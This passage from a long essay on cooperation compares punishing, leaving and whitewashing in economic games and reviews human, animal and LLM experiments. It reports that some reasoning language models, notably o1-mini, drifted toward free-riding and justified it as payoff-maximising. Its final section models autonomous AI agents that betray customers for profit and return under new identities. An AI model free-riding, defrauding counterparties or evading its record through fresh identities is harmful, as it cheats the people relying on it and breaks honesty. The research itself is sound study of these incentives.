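| Free to abstain, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Free to abstain, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Everyone must take part, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Free to abstain, but punishers fine abstainers too | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

Punishment therefore becomes established more easily when people are free to leave than when they are forced to take part. This is a problem for defenders of retaliation, because they need punishment most where nobody can opt out. Hauert and colleagues give preserving the climate as an example, and in their model such compulsory efforts end in defection. Punishment could still persist there if most people already practised it, but it would have to start some other way. The model is also favourable to punishment because its punishers fine only people who deserve it, whereas real players sometimes punish cooperators.

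### Moving to the group that punishes

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues describe the design in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023). The 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven populations of 12. In each round, they chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to their group's project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within the group.

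Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend theirs on each other, and each token either added one to another member's earnings or took away three. A group of full contributors who spent nothing on sanctions would earn 52 tokens each, while a group of free-riders would earn 40 each.

In *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk 2007), most people avoided the sanctioning group at first. A minority of committed cooperators joined it, contributed heavily and punished free-riders harshly. They lost money in the early rounds, but their group soon became the more profitable one and others followed. By the last round, 93 percent of participants were in it, and hardly anyone needed to punish. Its members contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who remained in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

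Participants could leave a group full of free-riders without working out who the free-riders were, but free-riders could move too, and they had good reason to follow the contributors. The threat of fines meant that a free-rider who moved had to start contributing. Hauert and colleagues add that people who freely accept the risk of punishment are unlikely to be defectors, so letting people choose also makes the sanctioning group safer to join.

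Gürerk then separated rewards from punishments. When the alternative group could only reward, cooperation started fairly high but declined, because contributors mostly rewarded one another and free-riders faced no punishment. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. When new participants saw the results of earlier games, they were less reluctant to join the punishing group, reached full cooperation sooner and punished less on the way.

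Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result met all their criteria for a successful replication in Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich. In Valencia, 92 percent of participants chose the sanctioning group, although its members contributed only about 11 tokens each. In Oxford, only 64 percent ended up in the sanctioning group, and its members did not earn significantly more than the others in Oxford or Warsaw. The preference for sanctions is therefore fairly robust among European participants, but the profit from them varies.

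Groups can also spend less on punishment when their members can refuse to help free-riders. Sigmund describes an experiment by Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski in which people alternated between a common-pool game with fines and one in which they could give to one another. Players could sanction a free-rider at no cost by giving him nothing. They fined less often and aimed the fines more at the worst offenders, and contributions rose further than with fines alone.

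### Language models and the same choice

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave large language models the choice between the two groups. Seven agents played for 15 rounds with the same payoffs as the human experiment. Some ran on conventional models, and others on "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

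| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conventional* | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| *Reasoning* | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
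| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The conventional models contributed more and, apart from GPT-4o-mini, nearly always chose the sanctioning group. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini drifted towards contributing nothing, and its written explanations described free-riding as the best way to maximise its own payoff when there were no sanctions. The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort kept their contributions roughly fixed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini only once each, so the results for those two are weaker evidence.

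None of this shows that punishment made the models cooperate. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Its agents cooperated though they were almost never penalized. The high-effort o3-mini agents, which punished the most relative to rewards, earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if none had contributed. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so their punishments must have destroyed more tokens than their contributions created.

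Changing the game's settings and rewording the prompt left the contrast between Llama and o1-mini largely intact. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected these results between January and March 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models. The table is therefore weak evidence of how current agents would choose.

### Punishers who end up poorer

The best-known objection to costly punishment comes from games between two people. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. Some could only cooperate or defect, while others could also pay 1 to take 4 from their partner. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting took 1 from the partner.

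Punishment raised the share of cooperative moves from 21 to 52 percent in the first version and from 43 to 60 percent in the second. Average earnings didn't change significantly in either, because punishment used up the gains from extra cooperation. The players who punished most earned the least, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. Successful players usually answered a defection with a defection, as tit-for-tat does, while unsuccessful ones answered it with punishment. Dreber and colleagues checked whether the punishers had met worse partners, but this didn't seem to explain the difference.

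*When Punishment Pays* replies that this result doesn't generalize. Players who punished had to give up their chance to cooperate in that round, and two players don't need punishment anyway, because each can defect against the other without hurting anyone else. Punishment is useful in larger groups, where it can single out one defector. The reply is right about groups, and it fits the arithmetic of the common pool, but it concedes the two-player case. If the baker deals only with the miller and can stop paying him in advance, hiring a carter to block the miller's road is usually a waste of money.

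### Punishment that provokes revenge

In Bone and colleagues' 2015 experiment, 120 people played 50 rounds in pairs. In each round they cooperated, defected or sat out, and then decided whether to punish, so they could both cooperate and punish. Paying 1 let a "strong" player take 4 from the partner, but let a "weak" player take only 1. Bone and colleagues expected weak players to give in to strong ones, much as a subordinate animal does to a dominant one.

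Punishment didn't increase cooperation in any pairing. The worst results came from pairs of strong players. After defecting against a cooperative partner, a strong player returned to cooperation 71 percent of the time if the partner didn't punish, but only 22 percent of the time if the partner did. Players chose whom to punish, so some of this gap may exist because the defectors they punished were more stubborn. Still, defectors responded far more to how the partner had played. Across the experiment, they returned to cooperation 48 percent of the time if the partner had cooperated and 10 percent if the partner had also defected.

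After a strong partner punished them, players punished back more than a fifth of the time, even when that partner was now cooperating. Others sat out the next round. Punishing a partner who is free to leave may therefore drive them away without changing their behavior.

One explanation was that players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so a punished player could not cooperate slightly more. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) instead let each player choose to cooperate for zero to five seconds. Whoever chose the shorter time received a bonus. Strong players could now pay 1 to take 6. Punishment still had no discernible effect on the target's next choice, and it provoked retaliation in every pairing.

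The fines may have been too small to deter people who wanted to beat their partner. If one player chose four seconds and the other five, they earned 10 and 4. A strong partner's punishment reduced this to 4 and 3, so the cheat was still ahead. Both would have earned 8 by choosing five seconds, so a player who expected the fine and cared only about money would have cooperated.

Players do seem to have expected retaliation. In both experiments, weak and strong players alike cooperated more when their partner was strong. The threat of retaliation thus seems to have deterred some defections, even though carrying it out did not reform players who had already defected. Similarly, by the end of Gürerk's experiment, people contributed almost everything and rarely had to punish.

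Revenge was also much harder in that experiment, because the screen showed members in a new random order each round. Where people can identify who punished them, the harm from revenge has to count against the policy. Bone and colleagues note that Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found that punishment raised earnings in long games, but Dirk Engelmann and Nikos Nikiforakis found that it lowered them, even in long games, when players could strike back. Bone and colleagues suggest that punishment is likely to work better when several group members punish together, or when a legitimate authority does it, because the target is then less able to take revenge and has less reason to blame the fine on one person's greed.

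### Rare in the wild, and perhaps for a reason

Biologists have found few clear cases of punishment keeping animals cooperative. Their usual definition is strict. According to *Punishment*, the punisher must accept a temporary loss to harm a cheat, and the cheat must then treat the punisher better. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females raising their young together didn't punish "lazy" partners that had been absent from the nest. The study adds the mice to a growing list of species in which punishment seems to play no part.

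As with the hunter-gatherers, though, a threat that works may leave few punishments to observe. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews evidence of such hidden threats among animals. They work only if the penalty is heavy enough and falls on the right individual, and if that individual can perceive it in advance. To find a hidden threat, researchers have to create a defection and see what follows. *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish* (Naef and Taborsky, 2020) reports such an experiment on a fish whose subordinates help raise the breeders' young, apparently in return for being allowed to stay. The researchers interfered separately with two kinds of help and found that the breeders controlled each kind differently, punishing only some failures.

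Cleaner fish provide a clearer example. A male and a smaller female sometimes clean a client together. If she bites the client, she gets to eat its mucus, but the client may leave, and both cleaners then lose the rest of the meal. Bone and colleagues report that the male then chases her, that she behaves better at their next inspection, and that she never chases him back. She would risk serious injury by chasing him, while the students in the laboratory risked a few pence.

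Most people are not in the male's position. Sigmund thinks people rarely punish each other directly outside the laboratory, because it is safer to gossip about a bully than to confront him, and because large societies discourage private punishment and leave it to courts and police. The baker is therefore more likely to report the tanner to a magistrate than to break his vats, and she and her neighbours will together pay for the magistrate through their taxes.

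## Whether leaving or retaliating disciplines defectors better

To compare leaving and retaliating fairly, Graser and colleagues constructed two rules that differ only in whether a player leaves or retaliates. Under both rules, a player defects in the first round with a new partner and cooperates from the second. Without this hazing round, a defector could cheat each new partner and leave. If the partner defects after the first round, a retaliator stays and defects for as long as the pair lasts, while a leaver returns to the matching pool.

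### A rare defector does better among leavers

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.8 again, a defector who never cooperates and never leaves can expect to take 2.4 from each new partner, like the runner in the earlier example, whichever rule the partner follows.

With a retaliator, he then gets 0 a round until the partnership ends by chance. Pairs last five rounds on average, so he earns 2.4/5 = 0.48 a round. A leaver ends the partnership after the second round, so he earns 1.33 a round among leavers, as the runner did. Graser and colleagues say the retaliator "binds" him, whereas the leaver frees him to exploit someone else.

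Retaliation is thus the heavier penalty when defectors are rare. But the defector would do better to cooperate in either population, because honest players average 1.6 a round in both. The heavier penalty matters only when relationships are short. With one hazing round, leavers can deter him only if δ is at least one half, while retaliators can deter him if it is at least one third.

Even this advantage depends on the defector staying to be punished. If he is free to leave, he can collect his payoff of 3 in the second round and go before his partner retaliates, so he earns 1.33 among retaliators too.

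Holding the defector also hurts the victim, who gets 0 a round while he stays. If nearly everyone in the pool is honest, a new partner would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her. Strangers get most of the benefit of her staying, because a defector cheats someone about once every six rounds among retaliators and more than twice as often among leavers.

### Leavers do better when defectors are common

The table shows what each type earns per round in a large population, calculated from Graser and colleagues' model with the same values.

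| Defectors in the population | A retaliator earns | A defector among retaliators earns | A leaver earns | A defector among leavers earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.60 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 25% | 1.16 | 0.36 | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In every row, defectors earn more among leavers than among retaliators. But whether a rule spreads depends on how its users do compared with the defectors around them. When defectors are very rare, retaliators out-earn them by 1.12 and leavers by only 0.27. When defectors make up 50 percent, leavers out-earn them by 0.71 and retaliators by 0.48.

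Assortment causes the reversal, because leavers keep only honest partners. When leavers and defectors each make up half the population, a leaver is paired with another leaver almost three quarters of the time, and most defectors are paired with each other. Retaliators never leave a partner, so they meet defectors exactly as often as they would under random pairing. They must make up an eighth of the population before they earn more than defectors do, while leavers need to make up only about 5 percent.

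### Leavers against retaliators

Leavers and retaliators can also compete within one population. They fare differently only after a partner cheats them. From then on, the retaliator gets 0 a round, while the leaver gets whatever it earns with a new partner. The retaliator therefore does better only if the leaver can expect to earn less than 0, because the pool contains so many defectors that the leaver would probably be cheated again. For that to happen with the values used here, more than ten in every eleven players in the pool must be defectors.

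Graser and colleagues prove that cooperation is already declining by the time retaliators do as well as leavers. When exactly ten in eleven players are defectors, leavers and retaliators both average 0, the payoff of mutual defection. Defectors can't average less than 0, because they never give anything up by cooperating, and they average more whenever they meet a cooperator. Their share therefore grows at that point, and a population with a larger share of defectors can never get back below it. Wherever cooperation survives, leavers do better than retaliators. The proof covers every value of *b* and δ and hazing periods of any length.

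It assumes that victims can find new partners immediately and without loss, that nobody defects by mistake, and that defectors never leave. The first two assumptions favour leaving, and without them the answer changes for many real victims.

### The 42 percent

Graser and colleagues also ran simulations in which almost any kind of strategy could evolve. Each of 100 players followed a small set of instructions for responding to each of their partner's moves. Players with higher payoffs had more offspring, and mutations occasionally changed the instructions. In one set of runs players could only cooperate or defect, and in the other they could also leave.

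Cooperation was 42 percent higher in relative terms with the option to leave, averaged over benefits from 1 to 6 times the cost and continuation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.95. Graser and colleagues warn against reading anything into the exact number, because their choice to stop at a benefit of 6 was somewhat arbitrary. The increase would have been larger had they stopped at 5 and a little smaller at 7. The direction is more informative than the size, since the option to leave did not reduce cooperation at any combination of benefit and continuation probability.

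Part of the increase occurs because populations of defectors turned cooperative sooner when players could leave. Trust-builders can then find each other without first losing anything to defectors.

Cooperation can also last longer when players leave defectors than when they retaliate. As in Hauert and colleagues' model, players who never penalise anyone can spread by luck in an honest population, until a defector arrives and exploits them. Populations of leavers and retaliators are equally prone to this. But if the defector arrives while some players still penalise, a population of leavers is more likely to recover, because the leavers end up paired with one another while the defectors drive out the players who tolerate them. This difference disappears if mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next appears.

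### One victim's choice

A victim has to decide whether to leave her partner, given the strangers she might meet next, but she can't choose the rule her whole population follows. Suppose the miller has cheated the baker, and the baker stops counting payoffs once chance breaks up a partnership. If she stays and defects back, she gets 0.

If she leaves, she gets 0 in the hazing round with a new miller and reaches the second round with probability δ. Let *q* be the share of millers in the pool who reciprocate. An honest one is worth *b* − *c* a round for 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and a cheat costs her *c* once. Leaving is therefore worth

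δ × [*q*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) − (1 − *q*)*c*].

With the usual values this is 0.8 × [10*q* − (1 − *q*)]. It is positive when

*q* > *c*(1 − δ)/[*c*(1 − δ) + *b* − *c*] = 0.2/2.2,

or about 9 percent. This is the same one in eleven that applied to the baker without a hazing round, because hazing shrinks her possible gain and her possible loss in the same proportion. It is also the break-even point in Graser and colleagues' proof, seen from one player's side.

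Searching usually takes time or money. If it costs her 1, the amount of one week's advance payment, she needs 0.8 × [10*q* − (1 − *q*)] to exceed 1, and the threshold for *q* rises to about 20 percent. The next table shows how this threshold depends on the length of relationships.

| δ | Average length of a pair | Free search | Search costs 1 | Search costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 20% | 60% | Never worthwhile |
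| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 9% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 5% | 10% | 15% |

A victim who expects a long relationship can gain by leaving a cheat even when most strangers are dishonest, since one good partner will make up for several bad ones. When relationships last only two rounds, modest difficulty in finding a new partner is enough to keep her with the cheat.

### What mistakes do to a rule that leaves at once

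Every defection discussed so far has been deliberate, but a miller can also deliver damp flour because the roof leaked. A baker who leaves after one bad delivery will lose honest millers as well as cheats.

Suppose honest players slip 5 percent of the time, defecting when they meant to cooperate. The chance that neither partner slips in a round of cooperation is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. If partners separate after the first slip, their cooperation lasts 3.6 rounds on average instead of 5, and both then go through hazing again with someone new. Their average payoff falls from 1.6 to 1.41 a round. It would fall to 1.09 if they answered the first slip by defecting on each other for good, and to 1.52 if they overlooked every slip.

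Mistakes therefore hurt leavers, but they hurt unforgiving retaliators much more. Overlooking every defection would be best in a population of honest players, but it would let a steady defector cheat the same partner every round.

Hazing makes some forgiveness worthwhile even for a victim who cares only about her own payoff. Suppose that half the millers in the pool are honest, search is free, and the baker will give up on cooperation if her next attempt fails. A new miller is worth 0.8 × (5 − 0.5) = 3.6 to her. If there is a chance *p* that her present miller is honest and merely slipped, he is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*), without the factor of 0.8, because they have already been through the hazing round. She should give him another chance as long as *p* is above about 42 percent, which is somewhat lower than the 50 percent chance that a new miller is honest.

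Hruschka and Henrich (2006) simulated players who could choose partners but sometimes made random errors. Cooperation emerged readily at a range of error rates. The successful players behaved more like ordinary friends than like out-for-tat players. They remembered their partners for a moderate time, forgave a good deal, and tended to defect against strangers once they had enough partners.

Graser and colleagues leave errors out of their model and cite a result that vanishingly small error rates have vanishingly small effects. That result is reassuring if the error rate is one in ten thousand, but it is little help in predicting the effects of a rate as high as one in twenty.

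### Tied pairs cooperated more in Beijing

The theory so far favours leaving over retaliating, at least where finding a new partner is easy and mistakes are rare. The clearest laboratory test suggests the opposite. In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016), 264 students at Beijing Normal University played a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. Some students had to stay with a partner until chance separated them, with a 5/6 probability of another round together. Others faced the same odds but could also leave after any round, and a last group got a new partner every round.

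| Condition | Cooperation in the first 10 rounds | In rounds 51 to 60 | Average over 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to a partner | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| Free to leave | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| New partner every round | 39% | 28% | 32% |

The option to leave was much better than constant reshuffling and clearly worse than having no way out.

Zhang and colleagues explain the steady level in the middle row with a model in which everybody, defectors included, leaves any partner who defects. Some players always cooperate and the rest always defect. The two types can coexist if ρ, the chance that a willing pair separates, satisfies

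ρ < (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)².

Here the right-hand side is 4/16, so willing pairs must last more than four rounds on average, or defectors take over. The earlier mixture of out-for-tat players and runners, which settled at 75 percent cooperators with ρ = 0.2, is one case of this model. With ρ = 1/6, as in the experiment, a population that starts with more than about 18 percent cooperators should settle at 82 percent.

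The students reached 56 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the many pairs that stayed together after a defection. Most students (85 percent) were significantly more likely to leave after a defection than after cooperation, so they had understood the principle. But they still stayed with a defecting partner 53 percent of the time, and often defected in return. When one partner cooperated and the other defected, the cooperator left only a third of the time, about as often as the defector did (35 percent).

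Leaving was therefore a weak penalty in practice, and the freedom to leave let many defectors escape retaliation. In the tied condition nobody could escape it, and the continuation probability of 5/6 was far above the 1/3 needed for retaliation to work.

This conflicts with Graser and colleagues' simulations, in which leaving never lowered cooperation, probably because the simulated populations kept falling into complete defection and the option to leave helped them recover. The students didn't need that help because they cooperated more than half the time from the beginning. They also seem to have made little use of hazing, and defect-and-run remains profitable when hazing is rare.

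### Why other experiments favour choice

In *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Barclay and Raihani (2016) found more cooperation when people could switch partners than when they couldn't. Their players could also punish, whereas Zhang and colleagues' tied students could respond to defection only by defecting. The option to punish may have reduced cooperation among Barclay and Raihani's tied players, since in the experiments by Dreber and by Bone described earlier, paying to punish one partner tended to use up the gains from cooperation or provoke revenge.

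Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2016), in *Reciprocity Evolving*, identify a more general problem with experiments that compare people tied to one partner with people who can switch. Those who can switch also deal with a larger set of people, so the effect of choice gets mixed up with the effect of anything that depends on the number of possible partners, such as the chance of meeting a new defector.

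To avoid this, Strømland and colleagues put 128 Norwegian students in fixed groups of eight for 30 rounds. In some groups the computer paired people at random each round. In others, each person named a preferred partner, and two people who named each other played together. Players gave up part of an endowment of 20 to produce something that both partners shared.

Contributions averaged about 42 percent of the endowment when players were paired randomly and 56 percent when they could choose partners. There were only four groups in each condition, so the statistical evidence is modest. Players used their choice to build lasting partnerships, which seems to account for the increase. They also gave more in the first round, before they had any partnership to protect, perhaps to attract a partner for later rounds. When the whole group of eight could chat after each round, contributions rose to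 about 70 percent, and adding partner choice made no difference.

The choice of baseline thus explains much of the disagreement. Students in both Zhang's and Strømland's studies cooperated more when they could keep a good partner than when they were constantly reshuffled. But partners in a stable pair already expect to keep interacting, which is what makes retaliation work, and the option to leave weakens that expectation.

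The network experiments by Rand and colleagues, described earlier, fit the same account. Fixed ties didn't sustain cooperation there, perhaps because players couldn't retaliate against one neighbour alone. Fixed ties help cooperation when a victim can retaliate specifically against the person who cheated her.

### Leaving over intentions, punishing over results

Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe people as punishing a partner to teach them to behave better and leaving to find a better partner. If this is right, the two responses should depend on different evidence.

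Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, tested this with dice. One player, the roller, divided $4 with a second player, the responder, by choosing and rolling one of two dice. The "selfish" die gave the roller everything two times in three and split the money equally otherwise. The "fair" die had the opposite odds. The choice of die showed what the roller intended, but a fair choice could still end badly for the responder.

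Some responders could give the roller up to 2 dollars or take away up to 2 dollars, at no cost to themselves. Others could keep the roller for a second round or switch to a new one. Each responder said in advance what they would do for every combination of die and result.

| Responders who took account of | When adding or taking money | When staying or switching |
|---|---|---|
| The roller's choice of die | 14 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
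| The result of the roll | 14 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

People who could leave looked mainly at their partner's intention, which predicts the partner's next choice better than the result does. People who could punish gave the result as much weight as the intention, so some penalised a roller who had made the fairest choice available. Martin and Cushman suggest that punishing accidents can be useful in general because it teaches careless partners to be careful. It could not do so here, because the roller could not have chosen better and the pair would not play again.

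This favors leaving when the victim knows the cause of the harm. A baker who knows that the miller's roof leaked will probably forgive him. But the dice game made intentions visible, and in most trades the victim sees only the goods she receives, so she has to judge by results.

The rollers' choices also differed, with about 52 percent choosing the fair die when the responder could leave and 18 percent when the responder could punish. This is weak evidence that rejection deters better, because each condition had fewer than 30 rollers and the rules of the game made punishment almost harmless. The experimenters carried out a responder's decision only one time in twelve. Choosing the selfish die was worth 67 cents on average, while the difference between the largest reward and the largest penalty was worth only 33 cents.

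However, money doesn't explain why rollers chose more fairly under the threat of switching, because a rejected roller lost nothing. Martin and Cushman suggest that people may dislike rejection. Alternatively, a small financial penalty may have displaced the rollers' own wish to be fair. Retaliation also fails to discipline defectors when victims are afraid to carry it out. In a pilot version with a second round, responders almost never punished, because they expected the roller to take revenge.

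### How easy switching changes the urge to punish

A partner with many alternatives can walk away from a punisher, so punishing should look less attractive where people can easily find new partners. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) tested this in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* with 1,039 people in the United States and Japan. Participants played a trust game without knowing that a computer simulated their partner. One player could send some of 100 points to the other, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the receiver decided how much to return. The sender could then give up 10 points to deduct 30 from the receiver, up to five times.

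Participants also rated how easily the people around them could form new relationships. Those who thought others could do so easily returned more and punished less, even after a partner had cheated them. This held in both countries, although Americans punished somewhat more than Japanese participants with similar ratings.

Half the participants also learned beforehand that they could change partners during the game, but this had no effect on how much they punished. People seem to have kept their everyday punishing habits during the 25-minute game. If so, laboratory results may partly reflect where the participants live, and a short experiment may miss how people would adapt to a market where switching had been easy for years. The ratings are also only correlated with punishing, so something else about these people could explain both.

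*Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice* provides some experimental support. In one of its studies, researchers varied cues that participants were being evaluated as possible partners. The cues made people cooperate more and punish less.

People have reason to be careful about punishing a partner, because the partner may leave. In Arai and colleagues' game, a partner's defection more than quadrupled the odds that a participant would choose to leave, and a partner's punishment tripled them. Punishment had the strongest effect on people who had behaved reasonably. Among receivers who returned 40 percent of the tripled points, which left both sides with nearly equal totals, 73 percent wanted a new partner if the sender punished them, compared with 33 percent if the sender did not. Punishment had no clear effect on leaving among receivers who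 had returned so little that the sender lost points.

So punishment drove away the partners most worth keeping and had little effect on those a victim might be glad to lose. The punishers didn't seem to be trying to save the relationship either, since the more they had paid to punish a partner, the more likely they were to leave. Martin and Cushman cite an experiment by Max Krasnow and colleagues that found the opposite. In that experiment, people who had punished a defector later trusted him as much as someone who had cooperated all along. Evidently some people punish as a first step to reconciliation, while others punish partners they are about to leave.

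Onlookers find it harder to judge someone's character from punishing than from helping. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people preferred partners who had spent more on punishing an unfair stranger, and those partners were more trustworthy. But the preference was stronger for people who had spent more on helping the stranger's victim. Generosity is usually a safer way to attract good partners.

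### When each answer is the better one

A victim should leave when she can easily find another partner, enough strangers (not necessarily most) are honest, and the next relationship is likely to last. She has to judge correctly how many strangers are honest, and one bad experience may make her too pessimistic about other people.

A victim gains by leaving only if the expected value of a new partner exceeds the cost of finding one. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.8, an honest new partner is worth 8, so a victim whose search cost is 8 gains nothing by leaving, even if every stranger is honest. She does better to stay and withhold cooperation until her partner resumes his. The same is true at lower search costs if strangers are mostly dishonest. Retaliation is also better when a defector cannot be excluded from a shared good.

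Withholding cooperation and taking a loss to harm a partner are very different forms of retaliation, and most of the evidence from pairs supports only withholding. In Zhang and colleagues' study, students who couldn't leave their partners did well when they could retaliate only by defecting in return. Taking a loss to harm a partner is worth considering only if losing the victim's cooperation wouldn't hurt him.

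The victim's interest can also diverge from her town's. If defectors are few and can't leave their partners, the town loses less to each defector when victims stay and retaliate. But each victim would rather leave and find an honest partner. A town that wants her to stay must either compensate her or make sure the defector's next partner hears about him.

If the defector can leave as easily as the victim, the victim can't make him stay and face retaliation. She might as well find a new partner, and any discipline he faces must come from how his next partners treat newcomers.

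## Whether defectors can return under a new identity

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. For example, if every baker in town refuses to deal with a miller, he can move his business, change its name and take orders again as a stranger. This doesn't affect a baker who has simply stopped dealing with him, but it defeats warnings and ostracism, which work only if the next baker knows who he is.

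A miller who cheats customers would find it hard to return under a new identity, because his face and his mill are hard to replace. Online, a new identity may take only a few keystrokes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an internet support group. After the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her too, and then she joined another group.

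Anyone who can create one new identity can usually create hundreds. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once, for example to write good reviews of itself. A defector can combine this with whitewashing, which is replacing an identity that has a bad record with a new one. The defector's other identities can then give the new one a good reputation.

### Why newcomers pay dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. After every round some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can look up the past moves made under each name. But any player can freely switch to a new name, and others then can't tell that player from a newcomer.

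If players had to keep their names, they could cooperate with everyone except those who had defected in the previous round. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, that rule sustains full cooperation as long as players stay for at least two rounds on average. When new names are free, defectors escape the penalty by taking one before the next round, and everybody cooperates with them again.

In theory, players could deter a defector from returning under a new identity by all agreeing to defect forever after a single defection. But one malicious player, or one mistyped key, would then end everyone's cooperation. Players could instead distrust newcomers only in the round after an established player has misbehaved, but this rule is also easily disrupted by a single malicious player or mistake. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium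 sustains much more cooperation than one in which newcomers always "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players.

For example, suppose that *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and that a fifth of the players are new each round. Veterans defect on newcomers, who must cooperate anyway to earn good standing, and all other pairs cooperate. A newcomer who meets a veteran gets −1 instead of 2. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1, but if he then takes a new name, he averages −0.4 in the next round instead of a veteran's 2.2. Since there is a one-in-five chance that he would have left by then, his expected loss is about 2.1, so he does better to cooperate with the other veteran and keep his name.

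Veterans exploit honest newcomers just as they exploit returning cheats. In this example, 32 percent of meetings pair a newcomer with a veteran, and each of those meetings produces a total payoff of 2 instead of 4. The population therefore loses 16 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. Players who stay long enough recover part of their initial loss by exploiting later newcomers. Someone who needs the market only once expects to lose 0.4 by entering, so she will stay away.

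These dues resemble the trust-building phase described earlier, but they apply only to players with new names. Because records are public, a veteran keeps her good standing when a partner cheats her.

A girl calling herself Kim spent months deceiving an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards, many members stopped posting, and the group began checking that people really were parents of premature babies. According to the report that Friedman and Resnick quote, this suspicion put some newcomers off.

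### When a good name is worth cashing in

Friedman and Resnick's players gain the same amount from every defection. In most markets, however, a trader with a better reputation receives larger orders and can steal more at once. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this problem in markets where AI agents sell services and handle payments on their own, and where nobody may be able to trace an agent to the person behind it.

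In their model, an agent's reputation has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports those ratings. Both range from 0 to 1. In the numerical examples, the agent's volume of business is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.09 has a volume of 0.3, the same as an agent with 0.3 on both.

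In each round the agent either works honestly or betrays its customers. Honest work earns a fee, and good work improves the agent's ratings. An agent that betrays its customers keeps a large share of what they entrusted to it, but must then pay a fixed cost and start again with almost no reputation.

In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, if a volume of 1 stands for $10,000 of business a round, the fee is 6 percent, a betrayal captures 70 percent of the volume, starting again costs $500, and a new identity attracts $100 of business a round. Suppose also that a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, so a steady income is worth ten times one round's earnings, and that reputations change so slowly that an honest agent's volume stays about the same.

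An agent with $8,000 of business earns $480 a round by staying honest, worth a total of $4,800. If it betrayed its customers, it would take $5,600, pay $500, and then earn $6 a round under its new name, worth $54 from the next round on. Betrayal is therefore worth $5,154, which is more than honesty. For an agent with $3,000 of business, honesty is worth $1,800 and betrayal only $1,654. Honesty and betrayal are worth the same at about $4,460 of business.

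An agent with a larger reputation has more to lose by betraying a partner, but it can also steal more. In this example, each extra dollar of business adds 60 cents to the value of honesty and 70 cents to the value of betrayal, so the temptation to betray grows with reputation. If a dollar in the next round were worth 95 cents now, each extra dollar of business would add $1.20 to the value of honesty, and a larger reputation would make the agent more reliable.

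Only the $500 cost keeps the smaller agent honest, and in the model every betrayal incurs it. An agent that could take the money and never come back would avoid this cost. With these values, such an agent would betray its customers whatever its size, because it would no longer need a good reputation.

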